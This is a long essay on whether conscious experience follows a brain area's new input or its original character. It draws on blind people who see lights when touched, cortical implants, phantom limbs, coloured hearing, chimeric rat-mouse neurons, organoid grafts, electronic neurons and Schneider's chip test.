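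His examiners measured how firm a touch had to be for him to feel it and how firm it had to be for him to see something. He could feel equally light touches with his hand in front of him or behind his head, but he needed a firmer touch to see anything when the hand was behind his head. Such a pattern would be hard to invent, so he was probably describing a real effect. He may still have imagined what he saw, because most people would find it easier to picture a hand in front of them than one behind them, where they have never seen it.

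Better evidence against imagination comes from a person who suddenly lost all sight through an injury in adulthood and afterwards sometimes saw lights on hearing a sound. Experimenters compared activity over the visual cortex for sounds that produced lights and sounds that did not. For meaningful sounds, the activity already differed 40 to 80 milliseconds after the sound began, which is too early for the person to have recognized the sound and decided to picture something. The lights also always appeared straight ahead, even when the sound came from the side or from behind. Someone imagining the source of a sound would more naturally picture it where the sound came from. TMS over the primary visual cortex produced lights of the same kind in the same part of space.

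Case reports like these can't show how common the experience is, because doctors are more likely to write about a blind patient who sees lights when touched than about one who doesn't. In the study by Ortiz and colleagues, only one of the seven participants who went blind at 16 or later saw lights, even after three months of training, so the effect may be unusual in people who lose their sight as adults.

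### Electrodes in the visual cortex

Researchers can use implants to test more directly whether the visual cortex can still produce visual experience after years of blindness. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the cortex, and researchers pass a small current through them and ask what the person experiences.

People usually report a phosphene when current is applied to their visual cortex. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, includes the description "like a star in the sky". The phosphene's position depends on which part of the cortex receives the current and matches the normal map of the visual field. The phosphene also moves with people's eyes.

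*Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years when she received an implant with 96 electrodes. Eighty-eight of the electrodes produced phosphenes (perceived lights), and electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate ones. After training, she could recognize some letters from patterns of phosphenes.

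Several such projects are under way, but no implant in the visual cortex is yet available for ordinary clinical use (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026, *The unexpected sight*). In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that a third person had received a 544-electrode implant developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology for people who have lost their sight. Its developers compare the result to seeing the world through the holes of a colander (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* reports that the second recipient, then 65, gradually lost his sight after a car accident at 17, and that researchers were still mapping his phosphenes.

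These results make it hard to argue that the visual cortex loses its connection with visual experience once the eyes stop working. Memory can't explain why moving the current to a different electrode moves the perceived light to the matching place in the visual field. The implants show that the visual cortex of someone who once saw can still produce sensations of light. But an electrode does not activate the cortex in the same way as a touch on the hand, so the results leave open whether touch signals can produce these sensations too.

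People who perceive no light may still have some connection between their eyes and visual cortex. Alfaro and colleagues' participant, a 65-year-old man, had perceived no light for more than three years after damage to both optic nerves. Two days after surgeons implanted the electrodes, he said that he could see people moving, and he correctly described the position of a researcher's arms every time. His sight improved until he could read large letters with the implant switched off, and some of it remained after surgeons removed the electrodes. Some fibres from his eyes must have survived, and the same may be true of other people who perceive no light, including the three in the touch experiment.

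### Remembering light or seeing it

There are two main explanations for why touch or sound would produce an experience of light. One is that the visual cortex keeps the visual character it acquired through sight, so touch signals that activate it produce visual experience. The other is that people recognize a shape by touch or hearing and then picture it from their memories of sight.

The second explanation fits The vOICe better than it fits the lines on the palm. Someone who hears a sound that represents a sink can picture the sink, and even the developer's website describes the sounds as a scaffold for mental imagery. But if the lights in the touch experiment were mental images, they should have been most common among people with the richest visual memories. None of the sighted participants saw lights, and only one of the seven people who had lost their sight at 16 or later did. Most of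 those who saw lights had lost their sight in early childhood.

A defender of the imagery explanation could reply that sighted people can tell picturing a line from seeing one because they see things every day. A blind person, who can no longer compare the two, may describe a vivid image as seeing. This could explain why the sighted participants reported nothing, but people who went blind as adults can't make the comparison either, and very few of them reported seeing lights.

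The two explanations overlap because visual imagery can itself involve the visual cortex. In both cases, the experience might be visual because the visual system is active. But only the first explanation gives a case of dominance, in which the visual cortex takes on a new kind of input and the resulting experience is still visual. If a person feels a line, recognizes it and pictures it, the visual cortex is receiving a kind of input it also received when the person could see and imagined something.

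An experimenter could help separate the explanations by asking people to picture a horizontal line while the pins form a vertical one. If the light they see stays vertical and they cannot change it, it is probably not deliberate imagery. An automatic association between touch and visual memories could still produce this result, so it would also help to record how soon after the touch the activity begins.

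The first explanation seems more likely for the lines on the palm and for the lights that followed sounds within a fraction of a second. Memory probably supplies much of the content of the detailed scenes that users of The vOICe describe. Both conclusions are uncertain, because the first depends mostly on seven people in one experiment and the second on a few personal accounts.

### People who have never seen

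If activity in the visual cortex produces visual experience because of earlier sight, people blind from birth should not experience light when that area is active. Some of them felt tingling after magnetic pulses. Like Kupers and colleagues, Frith (2011), in *What brain plasticity reveals about the nature of consciousness*, takes this as evidence that the location of brain activity does not determine the quality of the experience. The lights that other blind people see do not contradict Frith, since the same area could support different kinds of experience in people with different histories. But they suggest that new input to the area doesn't always change the kind of experience it supports.

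Other evidence from people blind from birth is scattered. PsyPost (2018) describes a musician who permanently lost his sight because he received too much oxygen as a premature baby. He regularly took LSD, which often causes visual hallucinations in sighted people. He said that it intensified sounds, touches and smells but never gave him a visual image, and that he could not imagine "what light or dark might look like". This is one man's recollection, and nobody measured whether the drug activated his visual cortex.

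Some people with very poor sight from infancy do have phosphenes. Three of the ten participants in a gene-therapy trial for Leber congenital amaurosis, an inherited disease of the retina, said they had seen phosphenes often throughout their lives (Ashtari, Cyckowski and colleagues, 2014, *fMRI of Retina-Originated Phosphenes Experienced by Patients with Leber Congenital Amaurosis*). But all three had some sight, and the phosphenes probably began in the diseased retina, so their visual cortex had always received signals from the eyes.

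None of the implant recipients described above was blind from birth. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, intends its Blindsight device to stimulate the visual cortex directly. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* quotes Musk's claim that even people who "have never seen" will be able to see with it. *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* (Delgado, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, Musk was still describing the first human implantation as close, so no result supports the claim.

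An implant in someone blind from birth would be a valuable test. If Kupers and colleagues are right about the tingling, a Braille reader might feel the current as touches on the fingers, whereas Musk's claim implies it should produce light. The person could at least say whether the sensation felt like touch or sound and whether it seemed to be on the body. An unfamiliar sensation that moved with the eyes would be some evidence for Musk's prediction, while touches on particular fingers would count against it.

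## Phantom limbs and coloured hearing

Hurley and Noë illustrate dominance with amputees who feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand, and with people who see colours when they hear words. In both cases, signals supposedly reach an area they don't normally reach, and the area keeps producing its usual kind of experience. More recent brain scans have cast doubt on whether the signals reach these areas.

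### A touch on the face, felt in the hand

Between 90 and 98 percent of people who lose a limb have a vivid impression that it is still there, according to *The perception of phantom limbs* (Ramachandran and Hirstein, 1998). The primary cortex for touch contains a map of the body, on which the hand lies between the face and the upper arm. In 1991 Pons and colleagues described monkeys whose brains had received no signals from one arm for 12 years. Cells in the hand area of the map now responded to touch on the lower face.

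Ramachandran wondered what a person with such a brain would feel. He and his colleagues tested a 17-year-old, V.Q., four weeks after he lost his left arm above the elbow. V.Q. kept his eyes shut and said where he felt the strokes of a cotton swab. When the swab touched his cheek, he felt it there and also in his missing thumb, as a tingle. A touch on the upper lip produced a tingle in the missing index finger, and one on the chin produced a tingle in the missing little finger. Warm water trickling down his face seemed to trickle down the missing arm too. Touching points on what remained of his upper arm had similar effects, but touching his neck, trunk or other arm did not.

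The hand's two neighbours on the map are the face and the upper arm. *Perceptual correlates of massive cortical reorganization* (Ramachandran, Rogers-Ramachandran and Stewart, 1992) proposes that when the hand stops sending signals, input from these neighbouring areas takes over the hand area. A touch on the cheek would then activate both the face area and the hand area, and the person would feel it in both places. Four weeks seemed too short for new nerve fibres to grow that far, so the paper suggests that everyone may have weak connections from the face to the hand area, which signals from the hand normally suppress.

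This explanation assumes that a neuron in the touch cortex stands for one particular feeling, such as a light touch on the thumb, whatever makes it fire. If that is right, the hand area has a new input but still produces the same kind of experience, as identity theorists would expect if the tissue had changed little.

Some of the early evidence fit less well. Only eight of the 18 patients Ramachandran's group had seen by 1998 felt sensations in the missing hand when their face was touched. In one of the others, a magnetic scan indicated that input from the face had reached the hand area, yet touching his face produced no feeling in the missing hand. Ramachandran and Hirstein also describe a patient whom Pascual-Leone and colleagues tested with TMS five weeks after an amputation. Pulses over the former hand area produced feelings in both the missing hand and the lower face. If the area had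 kept its old character, the patient should have had feelings only in the hand, unless the pulses also excited the neighbouring face area.

Patients who touched their own faces were often surprised to feel nothing in the missing hand. This seems to support Hurley and Noë, who predict that the feeling will move to the face once the patient's own movements control the touch. But Ramachandran and Hirstein found another possible explanation in a 16-year-old girl who had lost the nerve supply to one arm. The feeling in her phantom hand also disappeared when an examiner touched her face and her healthy hand at the same time. Touching your own face also stimulates the hand you use, and that might be enough to cancel the feeling.

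### The effect of suggestion

In most of these experiments, the examiner asked people what they felt in a missing hand, which may have encouraged them to report something. In *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation*, Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023) tested how much expectation contributes. They attached small vibrating motors to ten parts of the body in 18 amputees, 19 people born with one hand and 22 people with two hands. They falsely told everyone that some vibrations would stimulate a newly discovered type of nerve fibre and might cause a second sensation, usually in a hand. A coloured circle before each vibration indicated whether a second sensation was likely. The experimenter then left the room and a computer ran the trials.

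All three groups reported second sensations about equally often. People reported more of them when the circle had cued them to expect one. Amputees did not report significantly more in the missing hand than in the remaining one. Some people born with one hand reported sensations in a hand they had never had, and Amoruso and colleagues suspect that these participants were partly going along with the instructions.

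The experiment shows that suggestion can produce such reports, but not that it produced V.Q.'s. Giving everyone a strong expectation may have hidden a real difference between the groups. When the experimenters looked only at vibrations on the face, amputees tended to report more sensations in the missing hand, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Participants reported only which hand they felt something in, so the experiment did not test the most impressive part of Ramachandran's evidence, the match between points on the face and particular fingers.

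That match is less orderly in a larger group. *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* (2017) reports that eight of 19 people with a missing arm or hand felt a brush on the face somewhere in the missing limb, almost the same proportion as Ramachandran found. But touches on the cheek produced feelings in the little finger, first finger, thumb, back of the hand or elbow, depending on the person. Touches on the forehead had similar effects in three people. One of the eight had been born without the limb, so no amputation had deprived the hand area of its usual input.

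### Scans before and after an amputation

*Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) found that the brain's map of a hand can persist decades after amputation, although it should shrink or disappear if input from the face takes over the hand area. Many amputees can move their phantom fingers at will, and when some did so in a powerful scanner, each finger still had its own place on the map. But nobody had scanned these people before they lost the arm, so the map might have changed in ways the experiment could not detect.

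Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, solved this problem by finding people who were about to have an arm amputated for medical reasons. It took seven years to recruit 18 candidates, and only three completed the experiment. The researchers scanned these three twice before the operation and again three and six months afterwards. They scanned one again after a year and a half and another after five years. Sixteen people with two hands had four scans over a similar period, which showed how much a map varies without an amputation.

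In the scanner, participants tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips or curled their toes. After the operation, they tried to tap the missing fingers in the same way. The muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted as they tried, and attempted movements activated the cortex differently from imagined ones, so the participants were not just imagining the movements.

The hand's map stayed where it was. Six months after the operation, the pattern of activity for each phantom finger closely resembled the pattern for the real finger, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91. Schone and colleagues also trained a computer program to tell pairs of fingers apart using only the scans from before the amputation, then tested it on the phantom fingers. At the last scan, the program was right about 90 percent of the time for two participants and 67 percent for the third, compared with 50 percent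 for guessing. The third participant's last scan was five years after the operation. That participant already had trouble moving the fingers before losing the arm, and the program had also been less accurate on their scans from before the amputation.

The lips did not take over the hand area in any of the three. Their map kept its boundaries, and lip movements produced no more activity in the hand area than expected from the comparison group. The researchers also studied 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, and found similar maps of the hand and lips.

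In two participants, the activity for different fingers was slightly less distinct at the last scan, possibly because of the long gap between scans. Three people is a very small sample, but each person's map could be compared with their own earlier map, and the results agreed. A takeover on the scale that Pons described should have been obvious even in one person.

The difference from the monkeys may come from how researchers draw the maps. Pons and other experimenters touched different parts of an animal's body, then assigned each patch of cortex to the part that produced the strongest response. Pons's monkeys still had the arm, but it no longer sent signals to the brain, so touching the hand could produce no response. The experimenters also couldn't ask a monkey to try to move the hand. A weak response to the face was therefore enough to make the hand area look like part of the face area.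 According to *Against cortical reorganisation*, the monkeys' hand area responded much more weakly to the lips than their normal face area did.

*Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025) reports two objections from other neuroscientists. Ben Godde points out that the participants moved their lips, whereas the experimenters had touched the monkeys. Signals that accompany a movement command might keep a map stable while the response to touch changes. Godde adds that the participants' arms were already damaged, so some change may have happened before the first scan. Tamar Makin, who led the study, replies that moving the lips also stimulates the skin, so the scans should have shown any spread of touch signals from the lips into the hand area. This is a good reply for the lips, but it would still be worth brushing the cheek and chin in the scanner, since touches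 there produced V.Q.'s strangest sensations.

### What remains of the phantom-limb example

Some amputees may feel touches on the face in the missing hand even if the face does not take over the hand area. Weak signals from the face might reach the hand area without changing its map, much as Ramachandran's group first suggested, or face and hand signals might mix lower down, in the thalamus or brainstem. One of Amoruso and colleagues' participants had the classic pattern, in which touches on the face often produced sensations in the phantom hand. Yet scans of that person's hand area showed that activity for the face and activity for the phantom thumb were no more alike than usual. The scans used movement rather than touch, so they can't rule out a weak connection, but they provide no evidence of one. Without evidence that signals from the face reach the hand area, the sensation is not a clear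 case of dominance.

The phantom hand itself may be more informative. The hand area keeps its map of the fingers for decades after the hand is lost, and activity there still accompanies a feeling of having and moving a hand. That feeling therefore doesn't require continuing signals from a hand. The case isn't dominance as Hurley and Noë define it, because the area has lost an input without gaining a new one.

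Identity theorists can easily explain this, since both the tissue and the experience have survived. Functionalists can explain it too. Schone and colleagues think that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as those that accompany commands to move, maintain the map. If so, the hand area has lost one source of input but kept others, and it presumably still sends its output to the same places. Much of its functional role has survived along with the tissue, so the phantom hand doesn't favour either theory.

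### Words that have colours

In coloured hearing, a form of synaesthesia, people experience a colour with each spoken word, so "Wednesday" might always be yellow. Most people with the condition have had it for as long as they can remember, unlike the blind people who began to see lights after losing their sight.

Synaesthetes' colours can affect how well they perform a task, which suggests that the colours are more than a figure of speech. Hurley and Noë describe a test for people who see colours in printed numbers. Experimenters used 2s and 5s that were mirror images of each other, and hid a shape made of one numeral among copies of the other. Other people could not see the shape, but it stood out for the synaesthetes because they saw the two numerals in different colours.

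In 2002 Julia Nunn and colleagues scanned people with coloured hearing as they listened to words. The words activated part of the visual cortex in the left hemisphere that also responds when other people look at colours. The scientists found no such activity in people without synaesthesia, even when those people imagined colours they had been extensively trained to pair with the words. Nunn and colleagues also found no response to the words in the primary visual cortex.

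Hurley and Noë interpret coloured hearing as dominance between senses. Signals from hearing or language reach the colour area through an unusual connection, but the person still experiences colour. These signals add to the colour area's ordinary input from the eyes rather than replacing it. Hurley and Noë admit that they have no worked-out explanation of why the colour area dominates here.

### Gray's argument against functionalism

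Jeffrey Gray, a psychologist who worked on Nunn's experiment, thought that coloured hearing refuted functionalism. He and his colleagues argued this in *Implications of Synaesthesia for Functionalism* (2002) and returned to the argument in 2006. If the character of an experience is the same thing as its functional role, then experiences with different roles must differ in character. But a synaesthete can experience yellow both by looking at a lemon and by hearing "Wednesday". Looking at surfaces and listening to words are different functions, so the same kind of experience goes with two functions. Gray and his colleagues held that one real example of this is enough to show that functionalism is false.

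Most objections to functionalism instead ask us to imagine two people who function identically but have different experiences, perhaps because one sees red where the other sees green. Functionalists can reply that such people are impossible, but they can't say this about synaesthetes, because synaesthetes exist.

Gray's group also found people for whom the name of a colour produces a different colour, so that the word "red" might look green. These people were slower to name colours they saw, apparently because the colour from the word interfered. Gray and colleagues concluded that the two functions were different and could work against each other.

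The argument depends on which function is relevant. Looking and listening are things a whole person does, but functionalists identify an experience with the role of a particular state inside the person. One state can have more than one cause, as pain can come from a burn or a pinch. A functionalist can therefore say that light and words both cause the same colour state, which has much the same effects in either case.

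There is evidence for such shared effects. Synaesthetic colours can make a hidden shape stand out, as ordinary colours do. The slow naming that Gray's group observed is further evidence, because a colour produced by a word would be unlikely to slow the naming of a seen colour unless the two affected some of the same processes. Gray used this result against functionalism, but functionalists can cite it as evidence that the two colours have similar roles. The effect can be part of a functional role even though it is a nuisance, since such a role need not be useful.

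Gray could reply that many of the effects are different. Someone who sees a yellow lemon believes something yellow is in front of them and may reach for it, while a synaesthete who hears "Wednesday" does neither. But the experiences differ as well, because synaesthetes don't usually mistake the colour of a word for the colour of an object. Functionalists can try to match what the experiences share, the yellow, to the effects they share. Fiona Macpherson's *Synaesthesia, Functionalism and Phenomenology* (2007) examines Gray's argument and also concludes that functionalism survives it.

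Functionalists who give this reply need to specify, before looking at synaesthetes, which effects make an experience one of yellow. Otherwise they could always find some shared effect when two experiences seem alike and some difference when they don't, and no result could count against them. Gray's argument fails against a functionalist who allows a state to have several causes, but it shows how important it is to describe the functional role precisely.

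### Is the colour area really active?

Both earlier and later scans make Nunn's result look less secure. In 1995, Eraldo Paulesu and colleagues used PET to scan women with coloured hearing and found that words activated some visual areas but not the main colour area. Since then, most experiments have studied people who see colours in printed letters. Some of these found activity in the colour area and others did not.

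Jean-Michel Hupé and colleagues published one of the more careful negative results in 2012. They first showed people real colours to find the areas of each person's brain that responded to colour, then showed them letters that produced synaesthetic colours. The letters did not activate those areas. In a 2015 review, Hupé and Michel Dojat concluded that scans had not clearly identified any brain activity specific to synaesthetic experience. They blamed small groups and weak statistics for many of the positive results, and suggested that synaesthetic colours might be an unusual kind of childhood memory.

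Learning affects which colours some synaesthetes see. In 2013 Nathan Witthoft and Jonathan Winawer described 11 people whose colours for letters closely matched a set of coloured toy letters, which nearly all of them remembered owning as children. A child could learn these pairs without an unusual connection between hearing and colour. But learning doesn't explain why most children who play with coloured letters never become synaesthetes, and an unusual connection might still make these associations so vivid.

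A scan that finds no activity is also weak evidence that there is none, since a small group of neurons might respond without changing the blood supply enough to measure. Letters and spoken words may evoke colours in different ways. It is still uncertain whether coloured hearing involves the colour area in the way that Hurley and Noë's example requires.

Gray's argument against functionalism could still hold without this activity, because it depends on the colours being alike and the functions being different. The identity theory would then have a similar problem. If "Wednesday" and a lemon produce the same experience of yellow, but only the lemon activates the colour area, identity theorists must find another brain process that the two experiences share, or deny that the yellows are the same.

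## Circuits made partly of foreign neurons or electronics

A ferret's rewired auditory cortex and a blind reader's visual cortex both perform new functions, but they still consist of the individual's own cells. A few experiments also change the material, using neurons from another species or electronic parts to perform part of a function.

### Mice that smell with rat neurons

Rats and mice have evolved separately for roughly 10 to 20 million years. Throesch, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *Functional sensory circuits built from neurons of two species*, injected rat stem cells into mouse embryos a few days after conception. The rat cells formed neurons in most parts of the brain, in proportions that varied between animals. Neurons in a rat's cortex normally develop a day or two later than the matching neurons in a mouse, but in the mouse embryos they developed on the mouse's schedule and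 settled in the right layers. They also formed working connections with mouse neurons, which responded within 15 milliseconds when the experimenters used light to make the rat neurons fire in slices of brain.

To test whether rat neurons could take over a function, the experimenters needed mice that lacked it. Smell begins with sensory neurons in the nose, which send fibres to the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain, and the bulb passes their signals to the cortex. A toxin killed these neurons in one strain of mice, while in another strain a different toxin blocked their signals without killing them. The rat cells made neither toxin, so they could supply both strains with working sensory neurons.

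Some mice had rat sensory neurons on only one side of the nose. Smell signals stay on their own side of the brain on the way to the cortex, so the experimenters could compare the two halves of each brain. The smell cortex on the side with rat neurons contained more of a protein that neurons make after being active. Signals from the rat neurons had therefore reached the cortex, though this comparison used only two animals of each type.

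The experimenters then buried a cookie and timed how long each mouse took to find it. Rat neurons helped the mice whose own sensory neurons were dead, but not the mice whose neurons were alive but silent. Donor neurons from other mice helped in both cases. Throesch and colleagues suggest that the silent neurons may compete with the rat neurons and interfere with their signals. The rat cells had also generally contributed fewer neurons than the mouse donor cells, so their species may not explain why they were less effective.

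The cookie test is crude. In one group with dead sensory neurons and no donor cells, five of seven mice still found the cookie within 15 minutes. The test also can't show what the cookie smells like to the mouse. Rats have about 100 more types of smell receptor than mice, and the rat fibres mostly formed their own clusters in the bulb instead of joining the mouse clusters, so these animals might detect odours that ordinary mice cannot.

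An experimenter could adapt the ferret experiment to this question by teaching a mouse to recognize an odour through one nostril, using its own neurons, and then testing it through the other nostril, using only rat neurons. The present method can't produce such a mouse, because the toxins act on both sides of the nose. Even if it could, the mouse's choice would raise the same doubts as the ferrets' choice of a spout.

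Identity theorists and biological naturalists can accept this result, since one set of living mammalian neurons performed the function of another. The complete replacement was in the nose, although some rat neurons had spread through the brain. Pluchino and Lombardi (2024) discuss this experiment and a companion study in *Crossing species boundaries in regenerative neuroscience with rat–mouse brain chimeras*, and write that technical and ethical hurdles remain.

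### Human tissue in a rat's touch cortex

In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) grew organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue made from stem cells. They placed them in the touch cortex of rats three to seven days old, when fibres from the thalamus are still growing into the area. The rats did not reject the tissue because they lacked a normal immune system. The grafts grew ninefold in volume over three months. Fibres from the rats' thalamus and cortex connected to the human neurons, which sent fibres out into the rats' brains.

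When the experimenters moved the rats' whiskers, about 54 percent of the human neurons they had identified fired faster. The response peaked after about 650 milliseconds. A rat's own touch cortex responds within a few tens of milliseconds, so much of the signal probably reached the graft by indirect routes. The rats were under anaesthetic, so these recordings show that touch signals reached the human neurons but not that the rats felt anything.

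In a second experiment, the human neurons carried a protein that made them fire in blue light. The experimenters implanted an optical fibre in each graft and gave the rats water if they licked while a blue light was on, but not if they licked during a red one. After 15 days, eight of the nine rats had learned to lick more during the blue light. None of the nine comparison rats, whose grafts did not respond to light, learned this.

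The rats could therefore use activity in human neurons as a signal that water was available. The activity may have felt to them like a touch on the whiskers or like nothing they had felt before, or they may have learned to respond without feeling anything. An experimenter could narrow this down by first training rats to lick for a touch on the whiskers but not for a sound, and then turning on the blue light for the first time. If they licked, they would be treating activity in the graft more like a touch than like a sound. But the rats' own neurons might be producing any feeling, because the graft is connected to the surrounding cortex. Pulses to the visual cortex of Braille readers raise the same problem.

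The graft also didn't replace anything, since the rats still had their sense of touch and most of their own touch cortex. Nor was the human cortical tissue a working copy of the area around it. Revah and colleagues found no clear layers in it and none of the inhibitory cells that normally restrain activity in the cortex. Its neurons fired together in bursts about two seconds apart.

Later experiments have placed human tissue in the visual system. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* (2026) describes grafts in the visual cortex of adult mice, where many of the human neurons responded selectively to flashes and striped patterns. *From Brain Organoids to Translational Neurology* (2026) reports that grafts in the injured visual system of adult rats responded to visual stimuli. An injured brain is better for testing replacement because the graft might restore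 something the animal has lost. The most useful next step would be to copy the lesion experiments done in ferrets and hamsters by showing that an animal sees better with the graft, then disabling the graft to see whether the improvement disappears.

### Cochlear implants

For decades, surgeons have replaced part of the human hearing system with electronics. A cochlear implant does the work of the hair cells, which turn vibrations in the inner ear into nerve signals. A processor splits a microphone's sound into pitch bands, and a row of up to about 24 electrodes in the inner ear stimulates different parts of the auditory nerve. Many users can follow speech without lip-reading, which clinicians test by asking them to repeat words and sentences.

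Implant users say that they hear, which is good evidence about their experience. Those who lost their hearing as adults remember what voices sounded like, and often find that voices sound mechanical through the implant at first and more natural after some months. People with an implant in one ear and good hearing in the other can compare the two directly. Both groups already know what hearing is like, whereas people blind from birth who try a substitution device have never experienced sight.

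A person can therefore hear without working hair cells. But the implant sends its signals into a living auditory nerve, which leads to a living thalamus and cortex. Implants that stimulate the visual cortex also rely on living cortex to respond to the current. No theory in this debate requires hair cells to be conscious, so hearing through an implant poses little difficulty for any of them.

### An electronic neuron in a lobster

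Physicists and biologists in San Diego built electronic neurons and connected them to living neurons from the California spiny lobster (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000, *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*). The living neurons belong to a circuit of fourteen that controls the rhythm that moves food from the stomach into the rest of the digestive system. In one experiment, an electronic neuron replaced a cell that helps set the pace of this rhythm and was connected to two other living neurons in the circuit.

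Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, explain how such a device works. Its simplest version solves three equations continuously:

dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(−z + S(x + h))

Here x is the cell's voltage, y represents its fast currents, and z represents its slow ones. I is a steady input current, and the other letters are constants. Because μ is only about 0.002, z changes slowly. While the cell is firing, z builds up and pushes the voltage down until the firing stops. Then z falls and a new burst can begin.

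To connect the device to a living neuron, the experimenters put two fine glass electrodes into the cell, one to measure its voltage and one to inject current. The current was proportional to the voltage difference between the device and the neuron and had opposite signs in each, as in a natural electrical connection between neurons. In one test with a more complex device, the electronic and living neurons synchronized their bursts, but not the individual spikes within them. When the experimenters reversed the sign of the connection, the bursts alternated. Pairs of living neurons behave similarly.

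The University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1999) reported that removing key neurons disrupted the circuit's normal rhythm and that adding an electronic neuron restored it. *Reliable circuits from irregular neurons* (2000) also reports that electronic neurons restored patterns lost when neurons were removed. UCSD was wrong to call this the first time that artificial and living neurons had worked together in a network. In the early 1990s, Renaud-LeMasson, Marder and colleagues had already connected computer-simulated neurons to living ones in real time (*Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*).

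This replacement is much more radical than exchanging mouse neurons for rat neurons, because the electronic neuron has no membrane or metabolism and produces its bursts with amplifiers. But it preserved function only at a coarse level, since Pinto and colleagues matched the timing of bursts more closely than the timing of spikes. It also lacked receptors for the chemical messengers that can change how the living cells fire, so it could not have replaced a living cell in every situation.

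The experiment by Pinto and colleagues revealed nothing about experience. It used a cluster of lobster neurons isolated in a dish of salt water, and even in a whole lobster, there is little reason to think that the rhythm of the stomach feels like anything.

More recent devices have connected to cortical neurons, though on an equally small scale. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* (2026) describes an artificial synapse that linked two unconnected neurons in slices of rat cortex. At first, activity in one neuron did not make the other fire. As the experimenters kept stimulating the first neuron, the synapse's electrical resistance fell, and once it had dropped by about half, the second neuron fired reliably. The device thus copied the ability of biological synapses to strengthen with use, which the lobster device lacked.

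### Schneider's chip test

The San Diego group planned to keep replacing the lobster's neurons one at a time. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" that would do something similar to a person, who could say what it was like. David Chalmers and others had already used gradual replacement as a thought experiment, but Schneider presents her test as something engineers might one day carry out.

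Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe a test in which experimenters temporarily suppress a small part of the brain while a silicon chip receives its inputs and sends out signals in its place. The person then introspects and reports whether their experience has changed. If a chip replaced part of the visual cortex, for example, part of the scene might vanish, and the experimenters would stop. If nothing seems to be missing, they go on to the next part. The test succeeds completely if they replace the whole brain and the person never notices a loss.

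Schneider thinks the test is necessary because a chip might do a brain region's work without supporting consciousness. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter for life, so they may matter for consciousness too. Much of what the human brain does is also unconscious, including much of what a practised driver does. In Edge's *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider takes a "wait-and-see approach" to machine consciousness. The test is still a long way off, since *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (2026) describes chips that could replace lost cortex as hypothetical.

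Udell and Schwitzgebel object that a well-made chip would preserve the person's reports. Suppose one part of the brain introspects by querying other parts. When it queries a region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst and gets the usual answer, the person judges that they feel thirsty. A chip that reproduces the region's outputs will also reproduce that answer, so the person will sincerely report being thirsty even if the feeling has gone.

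This is a serious problem because only people who doubt that silicon can support consciousness need the test, and they start out distrusting what someone with a silicon brain says about their own experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason for these sceptics to trust the same person's reports when the brain is half silicon.

Schneider's answer depends partly on each step being small. Replacing one small part is unlikely to destroy someone's intelligence or consciousness all at once, so any loss should appear gradually, while the person still has enough of the original brain to notice it. Schneider also denies that the chips would be perfect copies. Udell and Schwitzgebel, citing Schneider and Mandik's *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, say she thinks silicon will differ from neurons in its fine workings. A chip could then do most of a region's job but send different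 signals to the parts of the brain that introspect. Engineers might deliberately build a chip that falsely signals consciousness, but Schneider thinks this would be difficult and unlikely.

Cases of brain damage provide some support for this answer. Some people can point to lights they say they don't see, so they notice that the experience is missing even though they have kept part of the function. But people with Anton's syndrome, who have gone blind through brain damage, insist that they can see. People can therefore fail to notice an enormous loss, and a gradual one may be even easier to miss.

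Engineers could build a misleading chip by accident, depending on how they design it. The San Diego group adjusted the output of their electronic neuron to resemble that of the living cell. If engineers fitted a chip to recordings of everything a brain region sends out, the chip would also reproduce the signals that the region sends to the areas used for introspection, so the person's reports would be weak evidence of experience. Suppose the engineers instead designed a chip only to detect a shortage of water and make the person look for a drink. If the person also reported feeling thirsty, that report would be better evidence, because the engineers would not have built it in. The person might still be inferring the thirst from a sudden interest in water.

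A report that something has gone missing would also be hard to interpret. Schneider accepts that faulty engineering might cause the loss, and would want to see many failures before attributing it to silicon itself. The suppressed tissue might also interfere with the chip, as the silent mouse neurons may have interfered with the rat neurons. A reported loss would not refute functionalism either, because a chip that changes what the person says has not preserved the whole functional role of the tissue it replaced. Repeated failures would still suggest that silicon cannot in practice do everything living tissue does.

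## Why experience follows the input in some cases and the brain area in others

If deference and dominance both occur, something must determine which of them happens in a given case. It might be which senses are involved, when in life the change happens, whether the subject's own movements control the input, or what the new input does to the brain. Any explanation has to fit these cases:

| Case | New input | When in life | Controlled by the subject's movements? | Experience |
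| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewired ferrets | light to auditory cortex | day after birth | yes | probably sight (deference) |
| Early-blind Braille readers | touch to visual cortex | infancy or childhood | yes | touch, by some reports (deference) |
| Camera-to-skin devices | scene to touch cortex, through the skin | any age | yes | disputed |
| The vOICe | scene to auditory cortex, through the ears | adulthood | yes | sight, in a few users |
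| Lines on the palm | touch to visual cortex | training at ages 14 to 72 | no | light, in 7 of 18 blind people (dominance) |
| Touch on an amputee's face | touch to hand area, if it gets there | after the amputation | no | touch on the missing hand (dominance) |
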